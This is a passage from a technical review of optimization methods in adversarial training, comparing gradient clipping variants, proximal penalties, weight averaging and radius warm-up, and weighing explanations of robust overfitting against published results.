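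Some recent methods avoid the derivative. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) treats PGD as an outside routine that returns a perturbation for given parameters, and uses neither the attack's objective nor its derivatives. In reinforcement learning, *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the interaction term and makes the leader learn much more slowly than the follower. This lets the follower stay close to its best response, much as a nearly complete search keeps the perturbation close to the worst case in adversarial training.

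### When is the anticipated loss smooth?

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) give a theoretical case for anticipation in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*. Since no practical search is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, they train against the perturbation that a particular search algorithm finds. They call the algorithm smooth if its output and the derivative of that output change gradually with the parameters. If the loss is also smooth, the gradient of the combined objective has no jumps.

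Gradient ascent without projection qualifies, but the constants can be very large. Let $s$ be the ascent step size times the constant that limits how fast the loss gradient can change. Fiez and colleagues prove that when the model's parameters change, the perturbation found after $K$ steps moves at most $(1+s)^K$ times as far, or $sK$ times as far if the loss is concave in the perturbation. With $s=0.5$ and ten steps, these limits are about 58 and 5. The bound on the curvature of the combined objective grows with the square of these limits, so an objective can be smooth and still have a gradient that changes too fast for any practical learning rate.

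Fiez and colleagues also allow the adversary to run several searches and keep the most harmful result. Even if each search is smooth, the objective has a kink wherever two searches tie for the most harmful result. Restarting PGD from several random points would reintroduce such kinks. Their convergence proof allows for these kinks by using a smoothed version of the objective that decreases almost steadily in expectation, which rules out endless cycling. Halving the target gradient norm multiplies the number of updates needed for the guarantee by 16.

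The theory does not hold with projection, because the derivative of the output changes abruptly when the perturbation reaches the limit. Fiez and colleagues therefore removed the projection in their experiment on the MNIST digits and took ten ascent steps of size 4. On average over five runs, the full gradient, which includes the interaction term, gave better robustness than the leader term alone. But without projection the perturbation has no fixed radius, so the experiment did not test quite the usual adversarial training problem.

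They also plotted the norm of the full gradient against the number of ascent steps at several points during training. The norm didn't grow exponentially, so the worst-case constants seem far too pessimistic for this network. The plot doesn't show how much the norm varied from one update to the next.

A simpler experiment separates the benefit of anticipation from that of restarting the search. Fiez and colleagues trained a two-parameter generative adversarial network in which ordinary gradient steps cycle around the solution. When the adversary restarted near zero and took ten steps before each update, the generator's parameter converged even without the interaction term, so the restart stopped the cycling. Anticipation made convergence faster because, near the solution, their settings make the two terms about equal on average, and including the interaction term roughly doubles the pull towards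 the solution.

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) apply the same gradient to agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Their method, ERNIE, perturbs what each agent observes and penalizes the resulting change in its choice of action. They found training with the usual min-max updates quite unstable. They hypothesize that having many agents learn at once is already unstable, and that the non-smooth worst-case loss amplifies this.

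To test the Stackelberg gradient, Bukharin and colleagues trained controllers for four traffic lights from ten random initializations and compared the sorted rewards under changed car speeds and noisy observations. The best runs did equally well with every method, but ERNIE's weaker runs did better than the baseline's. ERNIE also did better with the Stackelberg gradient than without it. They attribute this improvement to the leader's problem being smoother, but in the quadratic example anticipation raises the curvature. Consistent rewards across initializations are valuable, but they don't show that the gradients were steadier.

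### Limiting the gradient

A more direct approach leaves the objective alone and limits what a large gradient can do to the parameters. Dabouei and colleagues compare three ways of doing this, all with momentum:

- Batch clipping averages the gradients over the batch and, if the average is longer than a limit $C$, shortens it to $C$.
- SNGM (stochastic normalized gradient descent with momentum) divides the average gradient by its own norm, so that it always has length 1.
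- ENGM (example-normalized gradient descent with momentum) shortens the gradient of each example to at most $C$ before averaging.

For example, suppose a batch has three gradients with norms of 1, 2 and 30, all pointing the same way, and the next batch has norms of 1, 2 and 3. With $C=5$, the methods pass on these gradients:

| Method | First batch | Second batch | Coefficient of variation | Largest example's share, first batch | Variance divided by squared mean, first batch |
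|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11.00 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 91% | 1.5 |
| Batch clipping | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0.43 | 91% | 1.5 |
| SNGM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 91% | 1.5 |
| ENGM | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 63% | 0.4 |

Batch clipping and SNGM reduce fluctuation in the size of the update, but they scale every example's gradient in the batch by the same factor, so the example with a norm of 30 keeps its 91% share. ENGM reduces both the fluctuation and the disagreement between examples. If the largest gradient were at right angles to the other two, the unclipped average would point 84 degrees away from those two. Batch clipping and SNGM would leave that angle unchanged, while ENGM would reduce it to 59 degrees.

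None of the three methods removes a jump in the gradient. In the one-weight regression described earlier, the gradient switches between 0.75 and −0.25 on either side of the solution. Clipping at 5 would leave both values unchanged, and SNGM would turn them into 1 and −1. SNGM's normalization guarantees its perfect score in the table, so a fair comparison with other methods needs the norm recorded before normalization.

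Zhao, Xie and Li (2020), in *Stochastic Normalized Gradient Descent with Momentum for Large Batch Training*, designed SNGM for ordinary training. SNGM rescales every new gradient to length 1, so if momentum keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the previous direction, the accumulated direction can't be longer than $1/(1-\beta)$, which is 10 for the usual $\beta=0.9$. A single extreme batch therefore can't move the parameters far. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with one network, raising the batch size from 128 to 4,096 lowered momentum SGD's accuracy by 2.4 points. SNGM with the larger batch came within 0.2 points of the small-batch result.

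Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a smooth loss with constant $L$ and $T$ updates, the average norm of the true gradient is at most

$$\frac{2(1-\beta)\,(F_0-F_{\min})}{\eta T}+\frac{L\,\eta\,(1+\beta)}{(1-\beta)^2}+\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt B},$$

where $F_0$ and $F_{\min}$ are the initial and lowest losses and $\sigma^2$ is the gradient variance. The bound holds at any learning rate $\eta$, whereas the corresponding result for momentum SGD requires a small one. But neither longer training nor a lower learning rate reduces the last term. With batches of 128 and the variances that Dabouei and colleagues measured, it is 1.9 for ordinary training and 2.8 at the largest radius. The proof also doesn't cover the kinks in the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues extend it to losses whose curvature grows with the gradient, but these must still be twice differentiable.

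Dabouei and colleagues prove that the clipping in ENGM limits the gradient variance to $4C^2$. Every clipped gradient has a length of at most $C$, and so does their average, so no gradient can differ from the average by more than $2C$. The variance is in fact at most $C^2$, because it equals the mean squared norm minus the squared norm of the mean, and the mean squared norm is at most $C^2$. With their setting of $C=5$, the variance cannot exceed 25, whereas without clipping it was 185 at the usual perturbation radius of 8/255.

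A limit of 5 affects far more than rare outliers. The mean norm at that radius was 10, and if we treat the averages over epochs as one epoch, at least 12% of the images must have had gradient norms above the limit. For batch clipping, Dabouei and colleagues chose a limit of 25. The norm of an average gradient can't exceed the average of the individual norms, so this limit should act mainly on unusual batches.

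Clipping each example's gradient also changes where training settles. Suppose three examples have gradients of 1, 2 and −3 at the best value of a single parameter. The gradients sum to zero, so training should stay there. With $C=2$, the third becomes −2, the average becomes 0.33, and the update moves the parameter away. Batch clipping wouldn't move it, because the average is already zero. Dabouei and colleagues prove a convergence bound for ENGM that is proportional to $C$ and independent of the variance, but the bound doesn't guarantee that the true gradient goes to zero.

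Examples with large gradients lose influence. These are often the hard examples, whose gradients appear to grow most with the radius. Dabouei and colleagues also tried scaling up small gradients so that every example's gradient had the same norm. This gave slightly lower robust accuracy than momentum SGD, while ENGM gave higher. Setting $C$ very small lowered both clean and robust accuracy, and they compare this to training with a very low learning rate.

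### Making per-example clipping affordable

A normal backward pass gives only the average parameter gradient. ENGM needs the norm of each example's gradient, which in Dabouei and colleagues' implementation takes 128 separate passes for a batch of 128. They avoid most of these passes by using the input gradients instead. A single pass gives the input gradient of every image, because each image affects only its own loss.

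They found a strong linear relation between the two norms for 1,000 training images:

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_i\|\approx\gamma_1\,\|\nabla_x L_i\|+\gamma_0.$$

Logistic regression suggests why this works. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct label, the weight gradient has norm $(1-p)\|x\|$ and the input gradient has norm $(1-p)\|w\|$. Both are proportional to the error $1-p$, so their ratio, $\|x\|/\|w\|$, is the same for all inputs of equal norm. The ratio changes as the weights grow, which is a reason to re-estimate it throughout training.

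The faster method, A-ENGM, fits the line again every 50 updates and mixes the result with the previous estimate. It then gives each example the weight

$$w_i=\min\!\Big(\frac{C}{\gamma_1\|\nabla_x L_i\|+\gamma_0},\,1\Big)$$

and applies ordinary momentum SGD to the weighted loss. (The paper prints max in place of min in this formula and in the pseudocode, which would enlarge small gradients and leave large ones alone. Its definition of exact ENGM has min.) The average error in the estimated weights stayed below 10% in their tests. A still simpler version, N-ENGM, sets $\gamma_0$ to zero and absorbs $\gamma_1$ into the limit, so it never computes individual parameter gradients.

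Dabouei and colleagues timed the outer optimization on one GPU. The last column shows those times multiplied by the 46,800 updates in 120 epochs of CIFAR-10.

| Method | Seconds per update | Hours for 120 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 0.60 | 7.8 |
| Batch clipping | 0.61 | 7.9 |
| SNGM | 0.63 | 8.2 |
| N-ENGM | 0.75 | 9.8 |
| A-ENGM | 0.83 | 10.8 |
| ENGM | 5.06 | 65.8 |

Batch clipping takes so little compute that many training programs include it by default. Jiang and colleagues clipped the gradient norm at 1 when they fine-tuned language models with SMART. A plot of raw gradient norms from such a run would show spikes at full size, even though the optimizer received only the clipped gradients.

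### Holding back the parameters

SMART's second penalty discourages large changes in the model's predictions from one iteration to the next. If $F$ is the task loss plus the adversarial penalty, the next parameters are the solution of

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\; F(\theta)+\mu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_s\big(f(x_i,\theta),\,f(x_i,\theta_t)\big),$$

where $\ell_s$ is the KL divergence summed in both directions and $\mu$ sets the strength of the restraint. Optimizers call this a proximal term. It measures distance by the predictions, so parameters that barely affect the output can still move freely.

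An exact proximal step can stop the parameter from bouncing across a kink. On the earlier loss $|\theta|$, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 ended up alternating between 0.05 and −0.05. The corresponding proximal step minimizes $|\theta|+5(\theta-\theta_t)^2$. From 0.55, the parameter again moves to 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The next step takes it exactly to zero, where it stays, because the minimization accounts for the slope on both sides of the kink.

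Jiang and colleagues solve each of these problems only roughly, with a single Adam step. In the basic version shown above, that step starts from $\theta_t$, where the divergence between the new and old predictions and its gradient are both zero. The penalty would therefore not change the update, apart from random effects such as dropout.

The version they use avoids this by comparing the predictions with those of a running average of past parameters:

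$$\tilde\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}.$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 afterwards. If the parameters drifted at a constant rate, the average would lag behind them by 99 updates in the first phase and 999 in the second. The penalty therefore resists sustained movement, and it also changes the training gradients. However, a single gradient step is less stable than an exact proximal step, and the penalty itself adds some curvature.

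If the parameters change more slowly, the perturbations should too, so this term addresses the cause that Zuo and colleagues propose in the ARCH paper. If their translation runs with SMART included the term, it wasn't enough to reduce the fluctuation to ARCH's level.

Jiang and colleagues tested the two penalties separately on five language-understanding tasks. Removing the proximal term lowered the scores by 0 to 0.2 points, and removing the adversarial penalty lowered them by 0.2 to 0.8. On the smallest task, the full method raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, but the proximal term alone raised it to 70.8%. That second gain can't have come from steadier adversarial gradients, because the run had no adversarial perturbations.

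### Averaging the weights for evaluation

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, keep a similar running average, $\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta$, but use it only to evaluate the model. Training continues from the unaveraged parameters $\theta$, so the average doesn't change the perturbations, the stochastic gradients or their fluctuation.

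The loss $|\theta|$ shows why averaging the parameters can still help. When $\theta$ alternates between 0.05 and −0.05, the gradient jumps between 1 and −1. With $\tau=0.995$, the running average of $\theta$ settles to within about 0.0001 of the minimum, so the evaluated model is almost perfect even though training is as unstable as before.

On CIFAR-10, averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points over a baseline of 50.8%, and by 0.7 points when training included 500,000 additional images. Ten baseline runs without the additional images had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the first gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The averaged model also kept its high robust accuracy for about 25 epochs, while the ordinary model peaked briefly after the second cut in the learning rate. Gowal and colleagues point out that the exact stopping point therefore matters less.

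### Starting with a smaller radius

The possible size of a jump in the gradient is proportional to the perturbation radius, so training can begin with a small radius and increase it. Liu and colleagues tested two such warm-up schedules. At epoch $d$ of a warm-up lasting $D$ epochs, the radius is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}=(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac dD+\varepsilon_{\min}\quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon_{\cos}=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})+\varepsilon_{\min},$$

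except that it never goes below zero or above the target. With $\varepsilon_{\min}=0$, $\varepsilon_{\max}=16$ and a target of 8, both schedules reach the target halfway through the warm-up. A quarter of the way through, the linear radius is 4 and the cosine radius is 2.3.

Warm-up aims to move the network off the plateau near its random starting point before the perturbations become large. It doesn't make early gradients smaller, since Liu and colleagues found larger gradients and faster progress at small radii in the first 2,000 updates. Once the radius reaches its target, the bound on the jumps is the same as in ordinary adversarial training.

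On MNIST, both schedules worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant radius did. They sped up training at low learning rates and prevented divergence at high ones. Warming up the learning rate instead had no similar benefit, which suggests that the improvement came from the smaller perturbations and not just from shorter early steps.

For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues also tried a periodic version. They reset the radius and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150, saved the model at the end of each period, and combined the three models' predictions. The table gives the error under a 100-step attack on the cross-entropy loss with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

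| Radius during training | ResNet-18, one model | ResNet-18, three models | VGG, one model | VGG, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 57.3% | 50.3% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| Cosine warm-up | 56.2% | 49.7% | 57.8% | 54.4% |
| Linear warm-up | 55.7% | 49.7% | 57.7% | 54.3% |

Most of the improvement from the periodic version comes from the learning-rate resets and the combination of three models. With a constant radius, these alone lower the error by 7.0 points for ResNet-18 and 2.7 for VGG. With the same number of models, warm-up lowers the error by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Under AutoPGD with a different loss, the single VGG model did 0.2 points worse with cosine warm-up than with a constant radius. This difference is well within the variation between runs, but it is the one exception to Liu and colleagues' description of the schedules as better in all cases.

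Warm-up helped clean accuracy more in some cases. With three VGG models, the linear schedule reduced the error on unaltered images from 28.3% to 21.9%. Easier optimization may not explain all of that gain, because warm-up trains the network partly on weaker perturbations, which generally reduce clean accuracy less. A run with a constant radius equal to the schedule's average would help separate the two effects.

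## Do steadier gradients produce better models?

ARCH, which stores and reuses perturbations, beat both SMART, which searches for new ones at every update, and R3F, which uses random noise, on all six small translation tasks. ARCH also had the steadiest gradient norms of the three, and Zuo and colleagues conclude that lower gradient variance leads to better generalization. But SALT, a second method from the same group, scores higher than ARCH and does nothing specific to steady the gradients.

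### Translation

The table gives BLEU scores, which measure a translation's overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score is the mean of three runs. The languages are English (En), Vietnamese (Vi), German (De) and French (Fr).

| Method | Gradient-norm fluctuation | En–Vi | Vi–En | En–De | De–En | En–Fr | Fr–En |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Not reported | 30.3 | 28.7 | 28.3 | 34.7 | 39.3 | 38.2 |
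| R3F | Largest | 31.6 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 38.7 |
| SMART | Less than R3F | 31.5 | 30.1 | 29.2 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 38.9 |
| ARCH | Smallest | 32.0 | 30.4 | 29.4 | 36.1 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| SALT | Not reported | 32.8 | – | – | 36.8 | – | 39.7 |

R3F's gradient norms fluctuate the most, yet it scores only 0.1 to 0.3 points below SMART on five tasks and 0.1 above it on the sixth, English–Vietnamese. Zuo and colleagues plotted gradient norms for only two tasks, English–Vietnamese and German–English, and SMART leads by 0.1 on the latter. Each score comes from three runs, so differences this small could be chance. R3F's random perturbations are also weaker than SMART's, so R3F would probably score slightly lower even if fluctuation did not matter.

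ARCH's lead over SMART is larger, at 0.2 to 0.6 points, and appears on every task. This fits the idea that steadier gradients help, but ARCH also uses weaker perturbations and omits SMART's second penalty, either of which could have raised the scores.

SALT's results are harder to reconcile with that idea. Like SMART, SALT searches for perturbations at the current parameters before every update, which should make its gradients unstable if the ARCH paper's explanation is right. Yet it scores 0.4 to 0.8 points above ARCH on the three tasks reported in both papers, and its gain over SMART is about twice as large as ARCH's. In the SALT paper, Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to a better fit to unperturbed data. They did not publish SALT's gradient norms, so its gradients may have been steadier than the ARCH paper's explanation implies.

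This comparison combines results from two papers, and the ARCH paper cites SALT but doesn't test against it. But on these three tasks, the two papers report identical scores for the unperturbed model, FreeLB and SMART, so the group apparently used the same baseline runs for both.

In the SALT paper, free adversarial training, which reuses perturbations within a batch, scored 0.3 to 0.5 points below SMART, so reuse does not guarantee better translations. Adversarial training with perturbations that raise the loss on the correct translation scored 0.1 to 0.7 points below SMART. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to label leakage, in which a perturbation computed from the correct answer reveals that answer. The choice of loss can therefore change the score by about as much as the switch from SMART to ARCH.

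ARCH's advantage is less clear on the English–German dataset with 4.5 million sentence pairs. ARCH and SMART both score 29.8 BLEU. On sacreBLEU, a standardized version of BLEU, SALT scores 29.6, ARCH 29.4, SMART 29.1, R3F 29.0 and the unperturbed model 28.4.

### Language understanding

On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, ARCH and SALT have the same average score. The table also shows three of the eight tasks, with the number of training examples in each.

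| Method | RTE (2,500) | CoLA (8,500) | MNLI (393,000) | GLUE average | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 63.5 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| R3F | 70.4 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 47.8 |
| SMART | 71.2 | 59.1 | 85.6 | 83.8 | 47.8 |
| ARCH | 72.2 | 61.1 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 48.5 |
| SALT | 72.9 | 61.0 | 86.1 | 84.5 | 49.3 |

More than half of ARCH's 0.7-point lead over SMART comes from RTE and CoLA. The scores were computed on development sets, and RTE's has only 276 examples, so a one-point lead there is about three examples. On MNLI, the largest task, ARCH and SMART score the same.

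The GLUE comparison is also less controlled than the translation comparison. Zuo and colleagues copied SMART's scores from its original paper but ran the other methods themselves. They tried several batch sizes, learning rates and other settings for each task and reported the best result, which tends to inflate scores on small development sets. And since they plotted gradient norms only for translation, we can't tell from the GLUE scores whether steadier gradients coincide with better results.

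Adversarial NLI tests whether a model can judge if one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool language models. The table gives development-set accuracy. On the test set, ARCH scored 49.2%, SMART 48.9%, R3F 48.8% and the unperturbed model 48.4%. R3F and SMART scored almost the same on both sets, although Zuo and colleagues found a difference in their fluctuation in translation. The Adversarial NLI examples contain reworded or misleading text instead of perturbed embeddings, so the scores are weak evidence of resistance to the attacks used in training.

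### Image classifiers

Dabouei and colleagues compared seven ways of updating an image classifier's parameters while keeping the attack and the network the same. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255 and averaged each result over three runs. They measured robust overfitting as the fall in PGD accuracy from the best saved model to the last, expressed as a percentage of the best model's accuracy.

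| Optimizer | AutoAttack | PGD, best model | PGD, last model | Robust overfitting | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum SGD | 46.77% | 50.87% | 44.15% | 13.2% | 84.70% |
| Batch clipping | 47.59% | 51.88% | 46.62% | 10.1% | 83.98% |
| SNGM | 47.75% | 51.95% | 46.80% | 9.9% | 83.73% |
| F-ENGM | 46.54% | 50.05% | 44.04% | 12.0% | 82.91% |
| N-ENGM | 48.06% | 52.19% | 48.79% | 6.5% | 84.36% |
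| A-ENGM | 48.46% | 52.46% | 49.75% | 5.1% | 83.61% |
| ENGM | 49.24% | 53.04% | 52.76% | 3.9% | 83.44% |

ENGM, which caps the norm of each example's gradient, raises AutoAttack accuracy by 2.5 points and cuts robust overfitting from 13.2% to a reported 3.9%. The last row contains an error, because a fall in accuracy from 53.04% to 52.76% is a relative drop of only 0.5%, not 3.9%. ENGM overfits least whichever figure is wrong.

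SNGM gives every batch gradient the same norm, but it raises AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.0 point. If a steady norm were the main benefit, SNGM should do at least as well as ENGM, which still lets the norm vary.

Capping the gradient variance and giving every example's gradient the same norm are not enough to prevent robust overfitting, although Dabouei and colleagues suggest that strongly fluctuating gradients are a major cause of it. F-ENGM, the ENGM variant that equalizes the norms, caps the variance at the same level as ENGM, yet it does slightly worse than momentum SGD under both attacks and overfits almost as much.

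The two variants treat small gradients differently. With a limit of 5, ENGM leaves a gradient of length 0.1 unchanged, whereas F-ENGM would make it 50 times as long. Such small gradients usually come from images that the network already classifies confidently, so much of each F-ENGM update comes from examples from which the network can learn little more.

Dabouei and colleagues combined ENGM with standard adversarial training, its variants TRADES and MART, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), on three datasets. ENGM raised AutoAttack accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Clean accuracy rose in the three comparisons with AWP and fell in the other nine. The largest drop was on TinyImageNet with standard adversarial training, where clean accuracy fell from 35.7% to 29.8% while AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

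The highest AutoAttack accuracy that Dabouei and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 was 57.45%, with AWP and a larger network, compared with 56.17% for AWP with momentum SGD. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 98 CIFAR-10 models listed for the same radius on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Their robust accuracy averages 53.44%, and the best model, a much larger network, has since reached 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. On average, the 98 models are about 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture.

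### Shorter steps or different weights?

ENGM probably takes shorter steps at the same nominal learning rate, as well as changing the variance, because its limit of 5 is half the average length of single-example gradients at a radius of 8/255. The difference in step length should be largest after the learning rate was cut, when the unclipped gradients grew.

Dabouei and colleagues found that a very low clipping limit reduced overfitting further, and they take this as confirmation that high variance is harmful. But they also liken such a limit to a very small learning rate, which might reduce overfitting in the same way without changing the relative sizes of the examples' gradients. Their comparison of optimizers does not include momentum SGD at a lower learning rate.

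Shorter steps can't be the whole explanation, though. F-ENGM also shortens the large gradients, and it still overfits.

Clipping also makes weight decay relatively stronger. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every update, and clipping reduces the loss gradient but not this shrinkage. Dabouei and colleagues found that robustness depended much less on the weight-decay setting under ENGM than under momentum SGD. They suggest that strong weight decay helps momentum SGD resist the influence of examples with large gradients, whereas ENGM limits that influence directly.

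The remaining explanation is that ENGM helps by reducing the influence of the examples with the largest gradients, which are often the hardest to classify.

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when hard examples no longer influence training. After an initial period of adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10, they removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images and continued training.

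| Training images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images, like using ENGM, raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. When Lee and colleagues varied the number of images removed, robust accuracy rose until about a fifth of the dataset was gone, then fell. This pattern might also explain why F-ENGM fails. ENGM limits the influence of hard examples but still gives them more influence than easy ones, whereas F-ENGM gives both equal influence.

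Lee and colleagues also softened the labels of hard images, so that the network no longer had to be fully confident about them. This raised robust accuracy about as much as removing the images did, but lowered clean accuracy less. The harm from hard images can therefore be reduced without losing as much clean accuracy as removing them does.

Clipping each example's gradient separately can also help in training without an adversary. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, found that it outperformed both momentum SGD and ordinary gradient clipping when training an image classifier on CIFAR-100, even counting the extra computing time. Part of ENGM's benefit may therefore be unrelated to perturbations. However, Dabouei and colleagues found that momentum SGD did slightly better than ENGM when training on CIFAR-10 without perturbations, while ENGM did better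 at large perturbation radii.

### Other explanations of robust overfitting

Gradient variance and robust overfitting both increase with the perturbation radius, and both get worse after a cut in the learning rate. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows severe overfitting at a radius of 8/255 and much milder overfitting at 2/255. But the correlation doesn't establish that variance causes overfitting, because something else could cause both.

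One candidate explanation is that the network memorizes hard examples. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, robust accuracy began to fall on test images and rise on the hardest training images immediately after the learning-rate cut, while accuracy on the easiest training images did not change. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images classified all of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them classified almost none. When Lee and colleagues gave the hardest images random labels, robust accuracy on test images stayed about the same, so the correct labels had apparently done little to make the network more robust on new images.

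*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) also traces overfitting to particular examples. Lee and Chung trained each architecture 60 times, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and compared the models at their peak robust accuracy, before overfitting set in. All 60 ResNet-18 models misclassified the same 5,217 training images. The number was 1,559 for a much larger network, so whether an image can be learned robustly depends partly on network size.

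Lee and Chung then studied distillation, in which a network learns from the predicted probabilities of another network, the teacher. Teachers that were confident about these unlearnable images made robust overfitting worse, and uncertain teachers reduced it. Lee and Chung also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that confident labels on such images make the network memorize noise, which eventually outweighs what it has learned from other images. The proof assumes gradient descent on the whole dataset at every update, so overfitting in this setting does not require noise from random batches.

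Xiao and colleagues instead blame overfitting on jumps in the gradient of the worst-case loss. These jumps add a term to their generalization bound that grows with every update, so early stopping reduces it. Cyclic learning rates and weight averaging also reduce it. A lower learning rate would too, even if the gradients varied just as much between examples. This account gives another reason why ENGM's shorter steps might reduce overfitting.

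*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares optimizers and shows that controlling the update size does not reliably prevent overfitting. One of them, Muon, replaces the accumulated gradient of each weight matrix with an approximately orthogonal matrix, so a longer gradient in the same direction does not produce a larger update. SNGM shares this property, and neither method limits the gradients of single examples. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the best and last saved models, with the relative fall between them in brackets.

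| Network | SGD, best and last | Muon, best and last |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8%, 41.7% (8.9%) | 43.9%, 43.7% (0.4%) |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1%, 37.2% (15.6%) | 46.7%, 43.8% (6.2%) |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 31.0%, 26.2% (15.6%) | 30.4%, 19.9% (34.4%) |

Muon almost eliminates overfitting in the smallest network but lowers its peak accuracy. It improves both the peak and final accuracy of WideResNet but more than doubles the transformer's overfitting. A model that overfits less is not necessarily more robust: with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each parameter's step separately, WideResNet overfits by only 2.6%, but its accuracy peaks at 42.5%.

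Yan and colleagues also tested SAM, which favours flat regions of the loss but does not limit the gradients of individual examples. With SAM, WideResNet reached 46.1% at the checkpoint selected as best and 46.2% at the end of training. Flatness is another proposed explanation of robust overfitting, and this result supports it more directly than it supports an explanation based on gradient variance.
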